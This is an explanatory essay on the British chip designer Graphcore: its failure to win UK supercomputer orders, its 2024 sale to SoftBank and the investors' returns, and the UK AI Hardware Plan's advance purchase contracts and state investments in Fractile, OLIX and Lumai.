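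The two parties disagree about whether there had been any money to cut. Peter Kyle, Labour's science secretary, told a parliamentary committee that the project "did not exist in the first place" because the Conservatives had never funded it (Times Higher Education, *Kyle*, 2024). Griffith, by then in opposition, replied that it had been a clear priority and would have gone ahead within UKRI's overall budget (Parallel Parliament, *All 1 Debates between Dawn Butler and Andrew Griffith*).

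The earlier record partly supports Kyle. Parallel Parliament's *ICT* (2023) records that a week after the 2023 Budget the minister George Freeman described the £900 million as "subject to business case approval". UKRI attached the same condition when it named Edinburgh as the site. Yet Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) records that another minister, Viscount Camrose, told the House of Lords in October 2023 that the government had "confirmed the purchase" of the Edinburgh system, when it had confirmed only the site. A chip company that planned its business around such statements would have taken a considerable risk.

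The government revived the project in June 2025, when the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, committed up to £750 million to a new national supercomputer at Edinburgh, according to Times Higher Education's *Chancellor restores £750 million fund for Edinburgh supercomputer* (2025). By then, SoftBank had owned Graphcore for eleven months.

### Should the state have bought IPUs?

Supporters of a state order could expect it to bring Graphcore revenue, a well-known customer to show other buyers, and researchers who knew how to program its chip. Revenue is the easiest of these to check. A tenth of the AIRR's £300 million would have been worth about $37 million, or nearly fourteen times Graphcore's sales in 2022. But the company lost more than $200 million that year, so the order would have covered about two months of losses. Covering the full year's loss would have taken more than half of the £300 million,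 even if the chips had cost nothing to make.

The value of a famous customer is harder to judge. Graphcore's sales had fallen even though it already had several, including Argonne and Sandia, two US national laboratories. A purchase by the British government might have impressed foreign buyers more, but it could not have changed how well the chip handled large language models.

Toon's best argument to Sunak was that Arm, the Cambridge company whose processor designs are in most smartphones, had trained engineers who went on to found other British chip firms, and that public orders could help Graphcore do the same. An IPU machine open to every university would also have produced code, bug reports and graduates who knew Poplar. Graphcore lacked the base of software and trained users that Nvidia had, but building one takes years, and Graphcore had little more than a year left.

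McIntosh-Smith and colleagues were on the other side, since they had to run the machine. By requiring mature software, they protected researchers from having to spend their grants rewriting code that already worked on a GPU. A mistake would also have been expensive. They put the project's cost at over £300 million across five or six years, including electricity and staff.

HyperAI, a Dutch cloud company, had taken the risk on Graphcore that Toon wanted the British government to take. Its chief executive, Andrew Foe, believed in 2021 that Graphcore could be better than Nvidia. According to Techzine, HyperAI then could not get technical support, switched to Nvidia, and sued Graphcore for breach of contract in March 2024. Graphcore had laid off many of the people who might have helped. A national facility built on IPUs in 2023 would have depended on the same shrinking staff.

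The government's review offered a compromise between these positions. It proposed that the exascale computer and the AIRR provide capacity quickly, while regional machines tried out "a diverse breadth" of other AI chips. American laboratories had used IPUs similarly, as one of several experimental systems. The review also suggested that government could be a "buyer of first resort" for new technology, citing the American government's bulk purchase of integrated circuits in 1962. It proposed this for energy-saving computers, in a passage soon after a mention of Graphcore, and recommended studying whether it would work elsewhere in computing.

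A modest regional order would have been defensible on those terms, though it would not have rescued the company. Graphcore's chips used little energy on models that fitted in their memory, and researchers could have learned which work suited the chips without building the national AI machine around them. In November 2025 the UK Government (2025) adopted the broader idea, promising up to £100 million as a "first customer" for British AI chips.

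### The search for a buyer

By the end of 2023 Graphcore's owners were looking to sell. Chrysalis, a London investment fund, said in December that a company it part-owned was negotiating a sale, according to The Decoder. Chrysalis and Baillie Gifford had reportedly also raised the value of their Graphcore stakes after earlier write-downs, which suggests they expected an offer. In February 2024 The Telegraph reported talks with SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor that already controlled Arm. Graphcore hoped to sell for more than £400 million (about $504 million), according to DCD.

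The sale needed the government's consent. Under the National Security and Investment Act, in force since 2022, ministers can block a takeover or attach conditions if they think it threatens national security. The Investment Security Unit, which examines such deals, reviewed this one, and Yahoo! Finance's *Japanese deal for AI champion Graphcore faces national security review* called the review the final hurdle. The Cabinet Office would not discuss the case. It told UKTN, for *Bristol AI chip firm Graphcore acquired by Japan’s SoftBank* (2024), that it welcomed foreign investment but would intervene where it found a concern.

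Graphcore announced SoftBank's takeover on 11 July 2024, a week after the election. Toon said that the government had cleared the sale on security grounds and that the competition authority had also approved it. In *Graphcore joins SoftBank Group to build next generation of AI compute*, Toon (2024) said that Graphcore would keep its name as a wholly owned subsidiary of SoftBank. The headquarters stayed in Bristol, Toon and Knowles kept their jobs, and Toon promised to hire "quite significantly" in Britain.

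### The price and who received it

SoftBank and Graphcore did not disclose the price. Shilov (2024), in *Troubled AI Processor Developer Graphcore Finds a Buyer*, cites estimates of $400 million from EE Times and $500 million from the BBC, while other estimates reach just over $600 million. Toon called the $500 million figure inaccurate but would not say whether it was too high or too low. A price between $500 million and $600 million would be about a fifth of Graphcore's 2020 valuation of $2.77 billion.

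The price would also be less than the roughly $700 million investors had put in, which determined who was paid. Venture investors usually hold preference shares, which entitle them to get their money back before ordinary shareholders receive anything. If investors are owed $700 million and a sale raises $600 million, they take all of it. Sifted's *Graphcore acquired by SoftBank after months of speculation* (2024) reported from its sources that this had happened at Graphcore. Toon confirmed that employees' ordinary shares, held as stock options or restricted stock units (shares promised as part of their pay), were worth nothing.

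Toon apologised to former employees but called the sale "a great outcome" for current ones. Current employees' old shares were worthless too, so any gain must have come from keeping their jobs or from new terms under SoftBank. Toon received a payment, which he did not disclose. He also said that the investors were "all very happy". As a group they had lost money, so they can only have been happy compared with the total loss that Sequoia had already recorded. Molten Ventures, a London fund that first invested in 2016, received $26 million, according to Wise (2024).

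### Reactions and the comparison with Arm

Kyle, in office for less than a week, called the deal a "welcome end to the uncertainty" for Graphcore and its staff. BTW Media reported that Ben Barringer, a technology analyst, called it "another bitter blow" to Britain's financial markets. Toon blamed a lack of British capital. In Coulter's *Japan’s SoftBank acquires British AI chipmaker Graphcore*, he said that British pension funds had long been unwilling to back fast-growing companies and that most of Graphcore's money had come from abroad.

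Toon also said that the scale of AI had surprised him. Competitors were planning systems of 100,000 connected processors, and Graphcore, with 500 people, faced companies with tens of thousands. Some former employees instead told Sifted that management had made poor commercial and technical decisions, and that the AI market had moved away from what the company was good at. The sales record supports the former employees' account, because revenue was falling while Graphcore still had hundreds of millions of dollars to spend. Toon's point applies better to the company's future, since by 2024 even a good new chip would have needed far more capital than Graphcore could raise alone.

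Jon Peddie Research thought Graphcore was "just too late to market" as a product business and that SoftBank should turn it towards research. But the firm expected SoftBank to use Graphcore to let Arm work on AI chips without openly competing with customers such as Nvidia.

Many reports compared the sale with SoftBank's £24 billion purchase of Arm in 2016. Arm offers some reason for optimism about SoftBank as an owner. SoftBank floated Arm on the stock market in September 2023 at a value of about $55 billion, and by July 2024 it was worth close to $200 billion, according to TechCrunch. SoftBank still held about 90% of the shares (SiliconANGLE, 2024).

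When SoftBank bought Arm in 2016, Arm was profitable and earned fees from chipmakers all over the world. SoftBank paid some fifty times as much for it as for Graphcore, which had experienced engineers but a design that few customers wanted. Both sales let a foreign owner decide what a British company built and whom it supplied. Toon had complained to Sunak in 2023 that British inventions too often ended up "edged-out or bought-out by overseas rivals". Any British order for Graphcore's chips after July 2024 would go to a Japanese-owned supplier.

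## Graphcore under SoftBank and Britain's plan to buy its own chips, 2024 to 2026

Graphcore roughly doubled in size in its first two years under SoftBank, from about 500 staff at the time of the sale to nearly 1,000 by July 2026, according to Toon. It opened development centres in Austin, Texas, and in Bengaluru, India, and expanded in Taiwan, Poland, Cambridge and London. It was due to move into a purpose-built headquarters in Bristol that September.

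SoftBank paid for this growth. On 10 April 2026 Graphcore issued one new share, and SoftBank bought it for $457 million, Digital Today reported, citing CNBC. SoftBank already owned all the other shares, so the price per share means little. The payment was almost two-thirds of what Graphcore had raised as an independent company, and a person familiar with both firms said more funding would follow in 2026.

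Graphcore may spend much of the new money outside Britain. In October 2025 it said it would invest up to £1 billion in an AI campus in Bengaluru, nearly as much as the British government's whole plan for AI hardware. When Toon left, he did not say how many of the new jobs were in each country, so it is unclear how far he kept his 2024 promise to hire in Britain.

He stepped down as executive chair on 31 July 2026, leaving Marcus McElroy in charge, and co-founded BlankPage Capital, a venture firm for semiconductor and AI companies.

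### What Graphcore is building

Graphcore has said little about its next product. In its job ads, it invites engineers to build a "next generation AI stack", including chips, hardware and software. Toon's farewell note gives the transistor count of the company's first chip (23.6 billion) but does not describe a current chip.

Unconfirmed press reports have linked Graphcore to a SoftBank chip code-named Izanagi, supposedly meant for Stargate, the $500 billion data-centre project that SoftBank joined with OpenAI and Oracle. SoftBank's public comments are vaguer. Its founder, Masayoshi Son, has said that Graphcore could strengthen Arm's position in chip designs, and in 2025 SoftBank bought another chip designer, Ampere Computing. Graphcore's engineers may therefore be working on parts of a wider SoftBank project, with no plan to sell a new IPU to outside customers.

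Having a single rich owner solves the problem that nearly finished Graphcore in 2023, when its investors lost faith at about the same time, but it leaves the company with no other backer if SoftBank changes its mind. SoftBank borrows heavily and has committed tens of billions of dollars to AI, much of it to OpenAI. In October 2025 it sold its entire stake in Nvidia for $5.8 billion while raising money for such investments. It could also cut Graphcore, which has few known customers, to free up money for them.

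### The UK AI Hardware Plan

While Graphcore grew under its Japanese owner, the British government began to do some of what Toon had asked for in 2023. It made its first promise, of £100 million, in November 2025. Liz Kendall, then the science secretary, admitted that this "sounds small compared to the billions being spent" in America and China, according to *UK government will buy tech to boost AI sector*.

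She published a much larger plan, the UK AI Hardware Plan, on 8 June 2026. Its main sums total £1.1 billion. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Expression of Interest* (2026), a notice to organisations that might host the supercomputer, sets out how the money for the machine is divided.

| Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|
| Supercomputer: new inference chips, ordered in advance | £150m |
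| Supercomputer: more specialised chips, bought later | £250m |
| Supercomputer: established suppliers' hardware, data centre and infrastructure | £350m |
| Research, prototypes and testing | £120m |
| Skills | £80m |
| Venture fund run by Playground Global, an American firm | up to £150m |

The supercomputer will join Isambard-AI in the AIRR and combine a "spine" of established hardware with several kinds of inference chip. The first part should open in early 2028 and use up to 10 megawatts. The full machine should follow in the financial year 2029/30 and use 20 to 30 megawatts, compared with the five that Isambard-AI was designed for. Edinburgh's planned supercomputer is a separate project, for high-precision simulation.

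The government's choice of inference makes sense given Graphcore's troubles. Inference needs only about an eighth of the memory that training does, so a chip with limited memory can run a much larger model than it could train. Software is also less of an obstacle, because engineers can adapt one finished model to a new chip and then serve it to thousands of users, who don't need to know what it runs on.

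At least £20 million of the research money will expand the Scaling Inference Lab, a testing centre set up by ARIA, the government's agency for high-risk research. ARIA's *Scaling Compute* explains that each of the lab's racks combines one unproven technology with an otherwise working AI system, so that real users can run models on it and engineers can compare the performance of the whole system. A shared lab could do much of the adaptation work once and publish the results, where each of Graphcore's customers had to do that work alone, though companies would also find it harder to explain away a bad result.

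Ministers' hopes for the market are harder to believe. The UK government's *A decisive shift to power British AI* suggests that 5% of a trillion-dollar AI chip market in the early 2030s would bring Britain $50 billion in revenue, or about £36 billion at the exchange rate used in the announcement. A study that the government commissioned and published the same day forecasts that the entire British semiconductor industry will earn about £14 billion in 2030, or £17 billion if growth is high.

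### How the advance purchase works

The £150 million for inference chips takes the form of an advance market commitment, a binding promise to buy a product that does not yet exist commercially, provided that it meets a standard agreed beforehand. In outline, it works like this:

1. The government sets aside the money and specifies what the chips must do. In this case they must outperform the best hardware currently available.
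2. It chooses companies and signs contracts with them.
3. The companies finish their chips, and can show the contracts to private investors when they need more capital.
4. The government buys the hardware that meets the standard and installs it in the AIRR, where researchers use it for real work.

The promise is meant to change a company's calculation before it spends the money. Suppose that a chip costs $C$ to develop and has a probability $p$ of working, and that a working chip would earn a profit of $M$ from ordinary customers. If the government's order adds a further profit of $G$, the project is worth starting when

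$$p(M + G) > C$$

If the chip fails, the company earns neither $M$ nor $G$, so it still bears that risk. The government takes on part of the risk that a good chip doesn't sell.

Kendall's department modelled the scheme on the purchase of Covid vaccines, when governments signed contracts with named manufacturers before the vaccines had passed their trials. Economists proposed a purer form of the idea for vaccines in poor countries, in which any manufacturer that met the standard could claim the money. The British version is simpler to run, but officials must pick the likely winners early. A company that designs a better chip in 2027 will have to compete for the later £250 million.

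Hardware that meets the standard by beating the best chips available in 2026 could be ordinary by the time researchers use it, because Nvidia and its rivals will bring out new chips before 2028. If the government raises the standard as competing chips improve, it gets better hardware, but the companies lose the certainty that makes the promise valuable to them.

Toon's 2023 proposal differed in most of these respects. He wanted part of the budget reserved for British companies, and he offered IPUs that were already installed. The government would have run little risk of non-delivery, but the chips' weaknesses with large language models were already apparent. The IPUs could hardly have qualified under the new scheme, which is for products still in development that can beat the competition.

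### The winners, and who counts as British

The government planned to award the contracts in the summer of 2026 but did not announce them until 6 December. Fractile, OLIX and Lumai won contracts worth £146.8 million in total, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *British AI hardware pioneers backed with over £140 million in further support* (2026). Fractile is based in London and Bristol. Lumai, a University of Oxford spin-out, makes processors that compute with light, and will supply its Iris servers. Ministers expect the contracts to create 450 jobs.

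All three companies are young, and the orders are small compared with the cost of designing a chip. The total is roughly what Graphcore lost in 2022. An equal split would give each company about £49 million. If a company had a 50% chance of success and kept half of that as profit, the order would add about £12 million to its expected return. Fractile had raised more than £500 million from investors the month before, so its main benefit is probably a demanding customer that will test its chip in public. The revenue could matter much more to a smaller company.

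Ministers call the winners British, but the plan never defines a British firm. It offers support variously to "UK-based" and "UK" companies, and also aims to attract activity from firms with headquarters abroad. RCR Wireless' *UK pumps money into sovereign AI* (2026) points out that ministers promised £150 million for chips from "innovative startups and British firms" without making clear whether these were the same companies. The lack of a definition may be partly due to a World Trade Organization agreement, signed by Britain, that limits how far governments can favour domestic bidders.

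It is therefore unclear whether Graphcore could have won a contract. The company is based in Bristol and designs chips there, but SoftBank owns all of it. Foreign ownership can't be the whole test, because ministers describe Arm as a British success even though SoftBank controls it too. The plan names Fractile, OLIX, Lumai, Oriole Networks and Salience Labs as leading British hardware start-ups but does not mention Graphcore, which probably employs more people than most of them. Graphcore may not have wanted to bid. After receiving $457 million from SoftBank in a single payment, it needed a £49 million order much less than it would have in 2023.

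The plan does not cite Graphcore as a warning either. In her foreword, Kendall complains that British ideas are too often "commercialised elsewhere", and Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, has made the same complaint several times. Graphcore's sale fits that description well, but neither names the company in these statements, so any claim that the sale inspired the policy is an inference.

### The state as a shareholder

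The government is also buying shares in chip companies through its £500 million Sovereign AI fund. The fund joined a nine-figure investment in OLIX in August 2026. In November it invested in Fractile alongside the state-owned British Business Bank and private investors including CapitalG, Lightspeed and Redpoint. The Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026) puts the round at more than £500 million and Fractile's value at more than £5 billion.

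That is over twice Graphcore's peak valuation, though Fractile had not yet brought a chip to market. Graphcore had shipped two generations of processor by its peak in 2020. Demand for inference is far larger now than it was then, so the comparison doesn't prove that Fractile is overvalued. But the confidence of Graphcore's well-informed backers turned out to be a poor predictor of its sales.

The state's own holding is probably tiny. *Backing British AI Startups*, the UK Sovereign AI Fund's website, advertises investments of £1 million to £10 million, though its page description gives an upper limit of £20 million. Even £20 million would buy 0.4% of a company worth £5 billion. The British Business Bank's share would be additional.

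A stake of that size cannot stop a foreign takeover, because venture contracts commonly let a majority of shareholders force the rest to sell. To block a sale as a shareholder, the government would need a special right, such as a "golden share" with a veto. The fund advertises that it matches private investors' terms, which suggests that it does not usually ask for such a right. Ministers could still block a sale under the National Security and Investment Act, but they had that power in 2024 and let SoftBank buy Graphcore.

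The government is now both a shareholder in and a customer of Fractile and OLIX. Joost Verbek of Oriole Networks, a London company that makes optical links for data centres, told Raconteur that this combination creates "real demand for new technologies". It also gives officials a reason to be lenient when judging the chips, because a finding that Fractile's chip had missed its standard would reduce the value of the state's shares. The fund invested in Fractile less than four weeks before the contract announcement. Separating the engineers who test the chips from the officials who manage the investments would reduce this conflict of interest.

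The autumn Budget of 28 October added little for chip companies. John Healey, the chancellor, announced more than £700 million for AI safety and British technology firms (Koopman, 2026, *Budget 2026*). *Healey to unveil AI package with £100m biosecurity lab in Budget* (Ingham, 2026) lists £165 million for biosecurity and £120 million for the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for dangers. Sovereign AI received another £60 million, a 12% increase, to spread across every kind of AI company it backs.

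### Criticisms of the plan

Raconteur raises a common doubt, that much of the money may go to foreign companies rather than British ones. The supercomputer's budget makes this likely. Of its £750 million, £350 million is for established suppliers' hardware and for the building and its infrastructure. The later £250 million for specialised chips is open to competition, and American companies also make inference chips.

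In December the Cabinet Office's *Over £300 million of investment delivered in six months to reindustrialise Britain* (2026) counted the contracts for Fractile, OLIX and Lumai among its achievements, although the three companies still have to make the hardware, which is not due to start work until 2028. Narayan told the Financial Times in July that building chips at home was central to the new government's drive to reindustrialise, according to The News International's *Britain bets on chips to power its AI ambitions* (2026), though the plan says the most advanced factories are concentrated abroad.

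A shortage of engineers may be as serious as a shortage of money. The plan forecasts that the semiconductor industry will be 10,400 workers short by 2030, with the largest shortfall in chip design. It will raise the number of undergraduate bursaries from 300 to 500 a year and pay for more doctoral students, but few of them will be experienced designers by 2028. Fractile is expanding in Bristol, where Graphcore has its new headquarters and is recruiting with SoftBank's money. Some of the government's support could go towards higher salaries as the two companies compete for the same people.

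The start-ups also have established rivals. Harold (2026), in *Europe’s AI chip moment*, warns that Europe's new chip companies face revived incumbents.

### The "off switch" argument

The University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI*, published in June 2026, argues for the policy by describing British firms that had begun building on an advanced AI model and lost access overnight because of a decision in another country. It concludes that a country that rents its AI from abroad leaves someone else holding "the off switch". The university runs Isambard-AI, so it has an interest in public spending on computing. The reported loss of access is unconfirmed but plausible, since a company that runs a model on its own servers can cut off any customer, and its government can order it to.

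British chips would not have kept that model available, because its parameters would still have been on the foreign company's machines and the firms had no copy to run. They would have needed another model that they could download or train themselves, and enough computers under British control to run it. Isambard-AI's Nvidia chips could run such a model, because they are already in Bristol and would keep working if a foreign company withdrew its own model.

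Chips designed in Britain help with a different danger, that a foreign government or supplier refuses to sell the country more processors. Existing machines would keep working for some years, but Britain could not easily expand or replace them. A domestic designer would then be valuable if it could still get its chips made. TSMC in Taiwan would probably still make the most advanced ones, so a British design would protect more against an American export ban than against a war or blockade in Taiwan. Protection against a ban would also be incomplete, because American export rules can apply to foreign chips, as Graphcore found in China.
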